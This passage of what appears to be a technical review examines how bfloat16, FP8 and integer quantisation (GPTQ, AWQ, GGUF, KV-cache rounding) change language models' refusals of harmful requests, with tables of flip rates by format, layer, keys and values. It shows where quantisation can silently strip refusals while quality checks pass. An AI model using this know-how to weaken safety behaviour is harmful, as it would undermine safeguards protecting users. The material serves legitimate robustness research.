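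PrecisionDiff avoids this problem because it runs both copies of the model through the same code. When both copies use the same format, their outputs are identical, which confirms that nothing else differs. A researcher who compares bfloat16 in one program with float32 in another should first confirm that both programs give the model exactly the same input tokens, then run both in the same format to see how many refusals change without any difference in precision.

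## What happens to refusals at 8 bits and below

Researchers have tested how quantising models to 8 bits or fewer affects refusals far more often than they have tested the effect of bfloat16. Refusals usually survive at 8 bits. At 4 bits, models lose anywhere from almost none to most of their refusals, depending on the model and on how the software chooses the rounded values. Many of these formats produce a different kind of rounding error from bfloat16, so the results apply only partly to bfloat16.

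### One scale for many numbers

In bfloat16 each number has its own exponent, whereas integer quantisation gives a whole group of numbers one shared scale. In the version that Xu and colleagues use, a b-bit quantiser takes the smallest and largest values in the group and computes a step size s and an offset z:

s = (x_max − x_min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

z = round(−x_min / s)

Integer quantization stores each number x as the integer q = round(x/s + z), limited to the range from 0 to 2ᵇ − 1, and later recovers it as (q − z)s. The rounding error can reach half a step, or s/2, for any number in the group, however small.

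A group of four numbers, 6.3, 0.4, 0.05 and −1.2, has a range of 7.5, so the step is 0.5 at 4 bits and about 0.029 at 8 bits. The table shows the values each format stores, including the two FP8 formats for comparison.

| Exact value | bfloat16 | 8-bit integer | 4-bit integer | FP8 E4M3 | FP8 E5M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | 6.3125 | 6.294 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 0.4004 | 0.412 | 0.5 | 0.406 | 0.375 |
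| 0.05 | 0.05005 | 0.059 | 0 | 0.051 | 0.047 |
| −1.2 | −1.2031 | −1.206 | −1 | −1.25 | −1.25 |

The 8-bit integer is closer to 6.3 than bfloat16 is, but its error on 0.05 is 18%. At 4 bits, 0.05 rounds to zero. A single large value therefore makes all the small values in its group less precise. Engineers reduce this error by using smaller groups, such as the values for one token or a block of 64 neighbouring channels, but each extra scale takes up memory.

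### GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF

The simplest way to quantise weights is to round each one to the nearest available value. GPTQ and AWQ are widely used methods that choose the rounded values more carefully. Both first run the model on calibration text and record the inputs that reach each layer.

GPTQ is designed to preserve each layer's output when it quantises the weights. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (2025) describes this as a quadratic reconstruction problem. Given a weight matrix W and recorded inputs X, GPTQ looks for a quantised matrix Ŵ that makes ‖WX − ŴX‖² small. It rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for each error. Suppose two weights of 0.4 always receive equal inputs and the quantisation step is 1. Rounding them separately makes both 0, so the output is also 0. GPTQ rounds the first to 0, raises the second to 0.8 and rounds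 that to 1, which makes the output 25% too large.

AWQ identifies the channels that matter most on the calibration text. It multiplies their weights by a factor before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor. Without rounding, the two changes would cancel exactly. If the group's step size stays the same, doubling a weight halves its relative rounding error.

Both methods fit the calibration text. If that text contains few harmful requests, an error that affects only refusals has little effect on the fit. A model could plausibly lose refusals this way and still write fluently, although this is an inference from how the methods work.

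The programs llama.cpp and Ollama run models stored in the GGUF file format. These models come in several precisions with names such as Q8_0 and Q4_K_M, where the digit after the Q is roughly the number of bits per weight. The files store a scale for each small block of weights, and mixed formats such as Q4_K_M keep some matrices at higher precision than the name suggests.

### Different results at the same number of bits

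Early studies found that the effect depends on the quantisation method. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan et al., 2024) reported that a 4-bit model kept the trustworthiness of the original, while 3-bit quantisation tended to reduce it considerably. Moderate quantisation improved some scores, such as those for ethics and fairness. In *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* (2024), Llama-2 7B with 3-bit weights answered some ethical questions that it had declined in float16, but with AWQ it stopped answering some sensitive questions that it had answered before.

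*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) is a much larger comparison of 51 combinations of model and format. It includes six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, a seven-level series of GGUF formats, and eleven 4-bit models made with AWQ or GPTQ. The table gives the largest change in refusal rate, up or down, for each format, as scored by a language model judge.

| Format | Models compared | Largest change in refusal rate (percentage points) |
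|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 |

From Q8_0 down to Q4_K_M, no refusal rate moved by more than three points. The percentages are consistent with a set of 220 harmful prompts, which would make 2.7 points about six prompts. AWQ and GPTQ also use 4 bits, but they changed refusal rates around 20 times as much as Q4_K_M and at least three times as much as Q2_K. The number of bits alone can't explain these differences.

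In seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ cases, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points while text quality stayed within two points of the baseline or improved. Kadadekar measured quality with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a reply with a reference text. Refusals fell by 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ in Llama 3.2 1B, by 55 with GPTQ in phi-2, and by 12 to 23 in Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. The other four cases are Qwen2.5 models. Quality and refusals both collapsed in the 1.5B model, and the 7B versions appear to have passed Kadadekar's checks.

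The 68-point loss appears to come from phrase matching, since the largest change by the judge's scoring for any GPTQ model was 51 points. The two scoring methods sometimes gave very different results, differing by 65 points for Mistral 7B in Q4_K_M. A second judge model relabelled 11,470 replies, agreed with the first on 90% of them, and confirmed all seven cases. No human reviewed the labels.

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods...* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii et al., 2025) uses bfloat16 as the baseline. The researchers asked two models 1,067 questions that GPT-4o had rated likely to be refused on ethical grounds. A judge model then decided whether each reply was safe, and a reply could be safe without being a refusal. The judge agreed with human reviewers 92% of the time. Besides AWQ, the researchers tested QUIK, which leaves the most important weights unquantised, and QuIP#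 and AQLM, which encode weights in groups.

| Version | Safe replies, Llama 3.1 8B | Safe replies, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was the best 4-bit method for Llama and the worst for Mistral. On Llama, AQLM at 2 bits was about as safe as AWQ at 4 bits and safer than QuIP# at 4 bits. Five linguists who rated some of the Llama replies found 7.4% unsafe in bfloat16, 7.8% with QUIK and 13.5% with 2-bit QuIP#. Another 6.3% of the 2-bit QuIP# replies were gibberish or repetition, so the whole model had deteriorated, not just its refusals.

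Other tests found almost no loss at 4 bits. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful prompts to models in bfloat16, 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Gemma 2 9B refused 95.8% of them in both bfloat16 and 8-bit, and 96.2% in 4-bit. Three standard Qwen3 models refused 2 to 3.5 percentage points more at 4 bits than in bfloat16. A separate classifier found no increase in harmful replies at 4 bits in any of these four models. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026), which covers small language models, reports that GPTQ kept Qwen2.5's trustworthiness scores stable from 8 bits down to 3. Both studies report only totals, not flips.

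### Losses that rounding may not explain

Part of the gap between GGUF and the other formats in Kadadekar's results may come from software. The GGUF models ran in Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ models ran in other programs. The 16-bit baseline appears to be part of the GGUF series, so the AWQ and GPTQ models probably differed from it in the program used, and perhaps the chat template, as well as the weights.

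Such an effect can be large. In Banterhearts' comparison, Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate was over 40 points lower in float16 on vLLM than in 8-bit on Ollama. Kadadekar's 4-bit versions of the same model also scored 8 points higher on text quality than the baseline, which would be a strange result of coarser rounding. The explanation fits Llama 3.2 3B less well, because that model refused more direct requests in vLLM than in Ollama. Its losses of 21 to 23 points with GPTQ and AWQ are therefore better evidence of damage from quantisation.

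*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four quantisation methods on Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, measuring the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Its best-known comparison, between the original Llama-2 at 0.3% and a 4-bit AWQ version at 42.4%, is misleading because the researchers also changed the sampling settings for the AWQ test to make refusals less likely.

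A fairer comparison in the same paper uses six sampling settings for every version. The original Llama-2 answered 18% to 30% of the requests, and the 4-bit AWQ version answered 30% to 42%. The increase was 4.5 to 17.3 points for Llama-2, depending on the setting, and 5.7 to 7.5 points for Gemma. So AWQ did weaken refusals in these tests, but much less than the headline suggests.

The 8-bit versions did almost as badly as the 4-bit ones. Averaged over the six settings, Llama-2's attack success rate rose by 10.0 points at 8 bits and 11.8 at 4 bits, and Gemma's by 6.0 and 6.2. For the same range of values, an 8-bit step is 17 times smaller than a 4-bit step. If rounding caused most of the increase, the increase should have been far smaller at 8 bits, so something else in the conversion may have contributed. In a separate test of Llama-2 with AWQ, the rate was 10.5% at 8 bits, 17.4% at 4 bits,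 29.5% at 3 bits and 38.6% at 2 bits, which looks more like an effect of rounding.

The other three methods, AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, also fine-tune the model. After fine-tuning on harmless conversations, Llama-2's attack success rate at 8 bits was 15% to 42%, compared with 0.3% originally. At 4 bits, it was less than two percentage points higher than at 8. Most of the rise from 0.3% probably came from the fine-tuning, which can weaken refusals even without quantisation. When the tuning data contained ten harmful examples, the 4-bit rates reached 71% to 85%.

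### Inside quantised models

Kadadekar also compared the eleven AWQ and GPTQ models with their 16-bit originals to look for internal changes that could explain the lost refusals. The refusal direction hardly moved. Its cosine similarity to the original was above 0.97 in every quantised model, an angle of less than about 14 degrees.

The cosine similarity doesn't show that the refusal signal was intact, because it measures only which way a direction points. Quantisation could halve the distance between harmful and harmless prompts along that direction, or shift every prompt toward the answering side, and the cosine would still be 1. In the refusal margin, r̂ · x − θ, the test checks the direction r̂ but not the prompt's position x or the boundary θ. The same pattern would appear if a different template caused some of the losses, provided the internal tests used one template throughout.

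Kadadekar also measured quantisation error in "safety-associated neurons", defined as the 5% in each layer whose activations differ most between harmful and harmless prompts. Their error was 1.39 times that of other neurons, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But the ratio was about the same in models that kept their refusals and models that lost them, so it can't explain why only some models failed. The way the neurons were chosen may also account for some of the difference, because neurons whose activations differ greatly between prompts tend to have large activations, which can have larger absolute errors. Changes in the model's uncertainty about the first token, and in how well its confidence matched its accuracy, didn't identify the failing models either.

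Prosvirnin and colleagues used a method that translates the activations just before the reply into lists of related words. Their main score is the probability that a random harmful prompt produces more safety-related words than a random harmless one. At 8 bits, the score changed by at most about 0.01 in any model. At 4 bits, it fell from 0.895 to 0.854 in Qwen3-1.7B, the largest drop in the study, yet the model refused slightly more harmful prompts than before. An internal sign that a model recognizes harmful prompts less well is therefore not enough to show that its refusals have weakened.

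### Quantising only the KV cache

Xu and colleagues quantised only the KV cache. They tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, using greedy decoding. At every layer, they rounded each token's keys and values to a set number of bits, with a separate scale for each token, and immediately converted them back. A classifier labelled the replies and agreed with human reviewers on 94% of a sample of 200.

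The table shows the conditional flip rate at each precision, with a 16-bit cache as the reference.

| Model | Refused at 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 98.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
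| Yi-1.5-34B | 94.8% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 96.9% | 0.6% | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.7% | 3.2% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0% | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% |

At 8 bits no model flipped more than about 3% of its refusals, and at 2 bits every model flipped at least half. In between, the results depend on the model. Gemma-2-9B still flipped only 0.8% at 3 bits, but it flipped 91.8% at 2 bits. Qwen-2.5-7B was already failing at 6 bits. In a smaller test, it refused 18 direct requests with a 16-bit cache but answered 5 of them at 6 bits and 15 at 5 bits.

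Qwen also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model does this, rose from 6.5 to 1,803 at 6 bits and to about 45,000 at 4 bits. The classifier labelled 97% of its 4-bit replies to harmless prompts as refusals, up from 5% at 16 bits. A model that answers most harmful requests and refuses nearly all harmless ones has probably lost the ability to respond sensibly to either, so it is unclear how many of the flipped replies would help anyone do harm.

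Mistral-7B is the better example of a loss of refusals that ordinary quality checks would miss. At 4 bits, its perplexity rose by only 3%, from 5.22 to 5.37, while 15.2% of its refusals flipped. By contrast, LLaMA-3.1-8B's perplexity rose from 6.4 to 31 at 3 bits, but only 1.7% of its refusals flipped.

The flip rate also depends on the prompts. On HarmBench, where all eleven models refused less often, 8-bit caches flipped between 0.5% and 10% of refusals. At 3 bits, 14.5% of Qwen-2.5-72B's refusals flipped on HarmBench but only 1.2% on AdvBench. This fits the margin estimate, because small errors should flip more refusals in a set with more borderline requests. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 changed the average flip rates by less than 5 percentage points in the four models that Xu and colleagues rechecked.

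### Why flips and total refusals can rise together

The conditional flip rate counts changes in one direction only. Let R be the original refusal rate, c the conditional flip rate, and g the share of originally answered prompts that the model now refuses. The new refusal rate is

R′ = R(1 − c) + (1 − R)g

The total rises whenever (1 − R)g is larger than Rc, even if c has also risen.

At 3 bits, LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 8 of the 484 requests it had refused before but refused 25 of the 36 it had answered, so its refusal rate rose from 93.1% to 96.3%. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B answered 50 of the 328 requests it had refused and refused 44 of the 192 it had answered. Xu and colleagues write that the model "loses 15.2% of its refusals", but its refusal rate fell by only 1.2 points, from 63.1% to 61.9%.

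The total doesn't show the 50 lost refusals, and the conditional rate wrongly suggests a large general shift toward compliance.

Coarse cache rounding can also make a model refuse more often while making it worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so a higher refusal total doesn't necessarily mean better safety. LLaMA-3.1-8B refused 7.6% of a set of harmless prompts with a 16-bit cache and 30.4% with a 3-bit one. With the 3-bit cache, it also answered 6.8% of the harmful prompts from the same collection that it had refused at 16 bits. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85% of the harmless prompts, up from 2%, and answered 55% of the harmful ones it had previously refused.

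### FP8 caches with three and four digits

The closest test of significand length is a small experiment by Xu and colleagues with FP8 caches. Each FP8 number has its own exponent, as in bfloat16, and the E4M3 format has one more significand bit than E5M2.

Qwen-2.5-7B, run in vLLM on 100 AdvBench requests, refused 99 with a 16-bit cache. It answered 7 of those 99 with an E4M3 cache (95% confidence interval 3.5% to 13.9%) and 30 with an E5M2 cache (22.1% to 40.0%). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the two formats is unlikely to be chance. The GPU, an RTX 3090, has no FP8 matrix units and must convert the stored values to a wider format before multiplying them, so the narrow accumulators of the H100's FP8 units did not affect these results.

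E5M2 did worse than E4M3 even though its wider range probably helped it. E5M2 can hold larger numbers and keeps full precision down to smaller ones, so a shortage of range should hurt E4M3 more. This suggests that E5M2 did worse because it has one fewer mantissa bit. Scale factors could still affect the size of the difference, because they determine how many values fall where a format has full precision.

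The experiment covers only one model, which is unusually sensitive to cache quantisation. The next table compares its FP8 results with the integer-cache results from the simulated test on all 520 requests.

| Cache format, Qwen-2.5-7B | Significant binary digits | Refusals answered |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer | About 8 for the largest values, fewer for small ones | 0.2% |
| FP8 E4M3 | 4 | 7.1% |
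| FP8 E5M2 | 3 | 30.3% |
| 4-bit integer | About 4 for the largest values, fewer for small ones | 90.3% |

An integer format loses roughly one significant bit each time a value halves in size, so it has no single significand length. The 4-bit integer and E4M3 are about equally precise for the largest values in a group, but the 4-bit integer flipped 90% of refusals and E4M3 flipped 7%, because E4M3 is more precise on small values. E4M3 did worse than the 8-bit integer, which takes the same space. The 8-bit integer stores the largest values much more exactly (6.294, compared with 6.5 for E4M3, in the earlier example), and large errors in those values may be what hurts Qwen. In a second test, on an AMD GPU with genuine 8-bit storage, the integer cache again did better, flipping 1 of 19 refusals compared with 3 of 19 for the FP8 cache.

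### What carries over to bfloat16

The FP8 results give only a rough estimate of how many refusals would flip in bfloat16, which has eight significant binary digits. Going from E5M2 to E4M3 added one digit and cut the flips by a factor of 4.3. If each of the next four digits had the same effect, a bfloat16 cache would flip about 0.02% of refusals. If each digit only halved the flips, in proportion to the rounding error, the rate would be 0.4%. Pairing opposite ends of the two confidence intervals widens the range to between practically zero and about 2%.

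Which of these curves applies depends on how the refusal margins are distributed. If every refused prompt has the same margin, then by the normal formula for flips, halving the typical error from one half of the margin to one quarter cuts the flip rate from 2.3% to 0.003%. If the margins are instead spread evenly down to zero, halving the error only halves the flip rate. Tests at 3 or 4 digits reveal little about the distribution because their results depend mostly on prompts with ordinary margins, while bfloat16 affects only the few prompts closest to the boundary.

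The other models don't appear to follow a general curve either. With an 8-bit cache, Mistral-7B flipped 2.7% of its refusals and Qwen-2.5-7B only 0.2%. At 4 bits, Mistral flipped 15.2% and Qwen 90.3%. A model that fails early as precision falls may therefore be among the most stable at higher precision, so Qwen's collapse at 6 bits is no reason to expect it to be especially fragile in bfloat16.

Xu and colleagues call their baseline FP16, but they loaded the models in bfloat16 wherever the GPU supported it, so fitting a curve to their results can't reveal refusals already lost relative to float32. The baseline in developers' own safety tests has the same limit.

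The 16-bit baseline also varied between runs. Qwen-2.5-7B followed 69.5% of the prompts in an instruction-following test in one 16-bit run and 64.0% in another. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to bfloat16 arithmetic and to GPU routines that varied between the two software environments. This test did not measure refusals, but it shows that some small changes at 8 bits could come from differences between runs rather than quantisation.

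These results support only a rough expectation that bfloat16 has a small effect on refusals. E4M3 flipped about 7% of refusals in a sensitive model, and bfloat16's unit roundoff is a sixteenth of E4M3's, so scaling in proportion gives an estimate of a few tenths of a percent. That is compatible with the roughly 1% found in the batching experiments, which counted flips in both directions. However, the FP8 test rounded only the cache, while a bfloat16 model also rounds the output of nearly every operation. A better test would run one model in float32 as a reference, then round its activations to 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 significant bits in turn, with the exponent range held fixed.

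## Which layers are most sensitive

A layer can be sensitive to precision in three senses. Its numbers may differ a lot between two formats, rounding it may change many refusals, or its weights may hold much of what the model learned in safety tuning. A layer that ranks high in one sense may rank low in another. Rounding errors in layer 0, the first layer, alter the input of every later layer, so they could change whether the model refuses even if all the safety tuning were in layer 10.

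The evidence for each sense of "sensitive" comes from a different precision. Comparisons of bfloat16 with float16 measure how much the numbers in each layer differ, but not how each layer's errors affect refusals. The tests that measure refusals layer by layer round the KV cache to 3 or 4 bits. The main study of where safety tuning is located in the model does not change the precision.

### Where the numbers differ most

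Wang and colleagues built PrecisionDiff to find prompts that a model refuses in one format and answers in another. To locate where the computations of the two copies of the model diverge, they recorded the output of every basic module, such as a weight matrix or a normalisation step, during the pass that produces the first token of the reply, before the two replies can differ.

They used two measures. The mean absolute difference of module i is

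μᵢ = (|aᵢ₁ − bᵢ₁| + |aᵢ₂ − bᵢ₂| + … + |aᵢN − bᵢN|) / N

where a and b are the outputs of the two copies and N is the number of entries. The relative divergence lift compares this difference with the largest one in any earlier module, Mᵢ:

Lᵢ = (μᵢ − Mᵢ) / (Mᵢ + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A lift of 1 means the difference is twice the largest difference in any earlier module, and a negative lift means an earlier module had a larger difference. Wang and colleagues classify the 5% of modules with the highest lift as critical.

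Most modules showed small differences. The lift was pronounced only in the input layer, the query and key projections in the first blocks, the final normalisation and the output head. The pattern was similar in all four models, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that it comes from the transformer design. But Vicuna and Guanaco are fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama models, and Mistral 7B has nearly the same design as Llama-2, so the four models are not independent examples.

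### How softmax and normalisation affect errors

Wang and colleagues attribute the peak at the query and key projections to the softmax that follows. Softmax exponentiates the attention scores, so an error of δ in the difference between two scores multiplies the ratio of their attention weights by e^δ.

Rounding one query entry and one key entry to bfloat16 gives their product a typical error of about 0.24%. If a single outlier channel supplies most of a score of 40, the score is off by about 0.1, which changes the ratio of that token's attention weight to any other token's by about 10%. Two tokens that shared the attention equally would then receive 52.5% and 47.5%. If one token already had 99% of the attention, the same error would move its share by only 0.1 percentage points. Rounding therefore causes large changes in attention mainly where it is split between several tokens.

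The explanation for the final normalisation is less convincing. Wang and colleagues point out that normalisation estimates the variance of the vector, which is prone to rounding error at low precision. In Llama-style models the step is

yᵢ = gᵢxᵢ / √(mean of the squared entries)

where gᵢ is a learned gain for each channel. An error in the square root rescales every entry by the same factor and leaves the direction of the vector unchanged. Common implementations also compute this step in float32. The gains could produce a peak more easily, because a gain of 5 multiplies both the value and its existing error by 5. That raises the absolute difference without making the vector any less accurate. Normalisation worsens the relative error only if its gains favour channels that are less accurate than the rest.

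### Limits of the PrecisionDiff measures

Both measures depend on the size of the activations. Suppose one module produces values around 1 and the next produces values around 10, both with a relative error of 0.2%. The mean absolute difference rises from 0.002 to 0.02, a lift of 9, although the second module is just as accurate as the first.

The output head in Du and colleagues' TinyLlama test had this problem on a smaller scale, with a lift of about 0.3 even though the relative difference halved.

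The lift formula is also biased towards the start of the network. The first module has no predecessor, so M is presumably zero and the lift is μ/ε, which is enormous for any nonzero difference. If the embedding table gives identical values in both formats, the same thing happens at the first module where a difference appears. Unless the researchers treated this case separately, the formula guarantees a peak near the input. Other early modules are also more likely than later ones to set a new maximum. If the differences came in random order, the chance would be one in two for the second module and one in a hundred for the hundredth.

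The 5% threshold always marks some modules as critical, however evenly the differences grow. In a 32-layer Llama model, which has more than 300 basic modules, it would mark about 16.

Another reason not to treat the result as a ranking for refusals is that the prompts came from PrecisionDiff's own searches, and Wang and colleagues give no profile for ordinary prompts. If ordinary prompts had the same peaks, the peaks would reflect the arithmetic in general rather than what makes a refusal flip. This seems likely, because in Du and colleagues' maths experiment the rounding errors were about the same size whether or not the replies diverged.

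The plotted results are labeled only "between different precisions". The study also tested 16-bit and 8-bit integers, so some profiles may not compare bfloat16 with float16.

Wang and colleagues did not test whether the critical modules cause the flips, though they suggest keeping these modules at higher precision. They could have raised one module at a time to float32 and counted how many replies changed back.

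### Position encoding in bfloat16

Rotary position encoding is another step where bfloat16 could cause unusually large errors. Most current models use it to represent the order of tokens. It rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a pair with frequency θ, the angle at position m is mθ. The rotation is useful because of the identity

cos(mθ)cos(nθ) + sin(mθ)sin(nθ) = cos((m − n)θ)

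which makes attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens and not on where the tokens are in the text.

Rounding breaks this identity slightly. With θ = 1, the exact result for any two neighbouring tokens is 0.5403. If the software rounds each sine and cosine to bfloat16, positions 0 and 1 give 0.5391, while positions 2 and 3 give 0.5400. The two results differ by about 0.2%, which is similar to the typical error from rounding a single number.

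The error is far worse if the software also stores the positions in bfloat16. Positions 256 and 257 become identical, and between 1,024 and 2,048 the format can represent only every eighth position. A position in that range can be off by 4, which for θ = 1 is an angle error of 4 radians, more than half a turn. Common implementations avoid this by computing the angles in float32 and rounding only the sines and cosines.

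A short harmful request may fit within the first 256 tokens, but one that follows a long system prompt or conversation won't. An implementation that kept positions in bfloat16 could therefore pass a test on short prompts and fail in use. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues separately tested how position encoding affects refusals, so these calculations show only how large the numerical error can be.

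### Rounding one layer's cache at a time

For each layer in turn, Xu and colleagues rounded the KV cache to 3 bits, kept all the other layers at 16 bits, and counted how many refusals turned into compliance. Their main scan used 63 prompts, of which each model refused roughly 30 to 60 at 16 bits. They ran a second full scan on AdvBench for five models.

The table shows the most sensitive layer in the small scan and that layer's flip rate on AdvBench. The last two columns show how many layers flipped more than 10% of refusals on their own.

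| Model | Layers | Most sensitive layer | Flips, small set | Flips, AdvBench | Layers over 10%, small set | Layers over 10%, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 0 | 68.8% | 82.9% | 8 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 3 | 34.2% | 22.3% | 12 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 30 | 1 | 33.3% | 17.6% | 5 | 3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 31 | 23.5% | 3.6% | 33 | 0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | 3 | 19.6% | 3.1% | 3 | 0 |
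| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 1 | 5.4% | 0.2% | 0 | No full scan |

Qwen's layer 0, Mistral's layer 3 and DeepSeek's layer 1 each ranked as their model's most sensitive layer in both scans and flipped many refusals each time. LLaMA's layer 3 also ranked first in both scans, but it flipped only 15 of 484 refusals on AdvBench.

The result for Yi did not replicate on AdvBench, where no layer flipped more than 5.9% of refusals and layer 31 ranked well below layer 12. Xu and colleagues describe Yi's safety behaviour as broadly distributed because 33 of its 48 layers exceeded 10% in the small scan. But Yi refused only 34 of the 63 prompts in that scan at 16 bits, so four flips were enough to exceed 10%. Gemma's 5.4% is only three prompts, and its layer 1 flipped just one refusal on AdvBench.

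The prompts probably explain part of the difference between the two scans. Yi refused 54% of the small set and 92% of AdvBench, which suggests that the small set contained more borderline requests.

In the remaining models, the most sensitive layer was usually further from the input. It was layer 12 of 32 in Phi-3.5-mini (19.6%), layer 14 of 40 in Mistral-Small-24B (8.3%) and layer 4 of 80 in Qwen-2.5-72B (51.9%). For Yi-1.5-34B, the paper gives layer 27 in one place and layer 32 in another, both with a rate of 8.7%.

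Rounding layer 11 of Mixtral-8x7B flipped 21.9% of refusals (7 of 32) in the layer scan. A summary table gives 67.3% for the same layer under the heading for single-layer flips, but that figure matches a separate test on 200 AdvBench prompts. That test seems to have rounded the whole cache, because it flipped 100% of LLaMA's refusals, whereas rounding LLaMA's most sensitive layer alone flipped only 3.1%. The 21.9% figure is therefore the one to compare with the other models.

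### Rounding several layers together

Testing layers one at a time can miss damage that builds up across layers, so Xu and colleagues also rounded growing groups of layers to 3 bits, starting from either end of the network. The table compares the two halves of four models on the small prompt set.

| Model | Most sensitive layer alone | First half | Second half | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
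| Mistral-7B | 34.2% | 76.3% | 21.1% | 60.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 23.5% | 94.1% | 58.8% | 70.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 19.6% | 58.7% | 56.5% | 91.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 51.9% | 94.4% | 27.8% | 88.9% |

Rounding the first half of the layers weakened refusals much more than rounding the second half in three of the four models, and slightly more in Phi. Yi was one of the three, even though its most sensitive single layer was in the second half. Errors in early layers pass through more of the network, so the same pattern is plausible for other kinds of rounding.

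Qwen-2.5-7B is the clearest case of one layer dominating. Rounding layer 0 alone flipped 68.8% of refusals, while rounding all 27 other layers flipped 33.3%. In Mistral, the damage came from a group of early layers. Rounding only layer 0 flipped 18.4% of refusals, rounding the first three layers flipped 47.4%, and rounding the first four flipped 81.6%.

Rounding more layers sometimes lowered the flip rate. Mistral's flip rate was 89.5% with its first seven layers rounded, but only 60.5% with all 32 rounded. Xu and colleagues suggest that later layers partly compensate. Another explanation is that a badly damaged model produces gibberish, which the classifier can mislabel as a refusal. Xu and colleagues found this in a related test of LLaMA, so a lower flip rate doesn't always mean that refusals were better preserved.

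With the whole cache at 4 bits, all 465 of Qwen-2.5-7B's flipped replies differed from the 16-bit reply at the first token, compared with only 8% of Mistral's 50. Another 74% of Mistral's first differed between the second and tenth tokens, and the rest later. Xu and colleagues think this reflects whether safety is concentrated in one layer or spread over many. But Qwen at 4 bits could barely predict ordinary text, so its replies would probably have diverged immediately on any prompt. Mistral's results are more informative because its language ability was almost intact. They suggest that a refusal can still flip several tokens into the reply.

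### Keys and values

Xu and colleagues also rounded the keys and the values separately, in all layers at once. The table shows the share of AdvBench refusals that flipped at 4 bits for the six models with more than a few flips.

| Model | Keys only | Values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 92.2% | 0.6% | 90.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 11.6% | 8.8% | 15.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.9% | 7.7% | 12.5% |
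| Yi-1.5-9B | 4.8% | 1.9% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.7% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2.2% | 3.4% | 4.8% |

They conclude that keys account for 76% to 102% of the damage in eight of nine models, with Phi as the exception. Each percentage is the flip rate from rounding keys alone divided by the rate from rounding both keys and values, so the percentages for keys and values need not add up to 100%. By the same calculation, values account for 58% of the damage in Mistral. The figure for keys in Gemma-2-9B is based on one flipped prompt. In Mistral-Small-24B, rounding both flipped no refusals, so the ratio is undefined.

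Keys clearly mattered more than values in Qwen, Yi and DeepSeek. The same was true in LLaMA at 3 bits, where rounding the keys flipped 18 refusals and rounding the values flipped none. The effects of rounding keys and values can also interact. In DeepSeek at 3 bits, rounding only the keys flipped 27.3% of refusals and rounding only the values flipped 4.7%, but rounding both flipped 51.6%.

The LLaMA test also shows that a classifier can mistake garbled replies for refusals. Rounding both keys and values flipped only 8 refusals, while rounding keys alone flipped 18. Xu and colleagues examined 16 prompts that flipped only when they rounded just the keys. Those replies averaged 1,137 characters and read fluently. With the values rounded too, the replies averaged 76 characters and were mostly garbled, and the classifier counted them as refusals.

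### Whether the cache results apply to bfloat16

The ranking of layers depends on the quantiser. The layer scans used one scale for all of a layer's keys and one for all of its values. When Xu and colleagues gave each token its own scale, still at 3 bits, the flip rate for Qwen's layer 27, which had been the second most sensitive, fell from 56.3% to zero. Layer 0 remained the most sensitive, at 96.9%.

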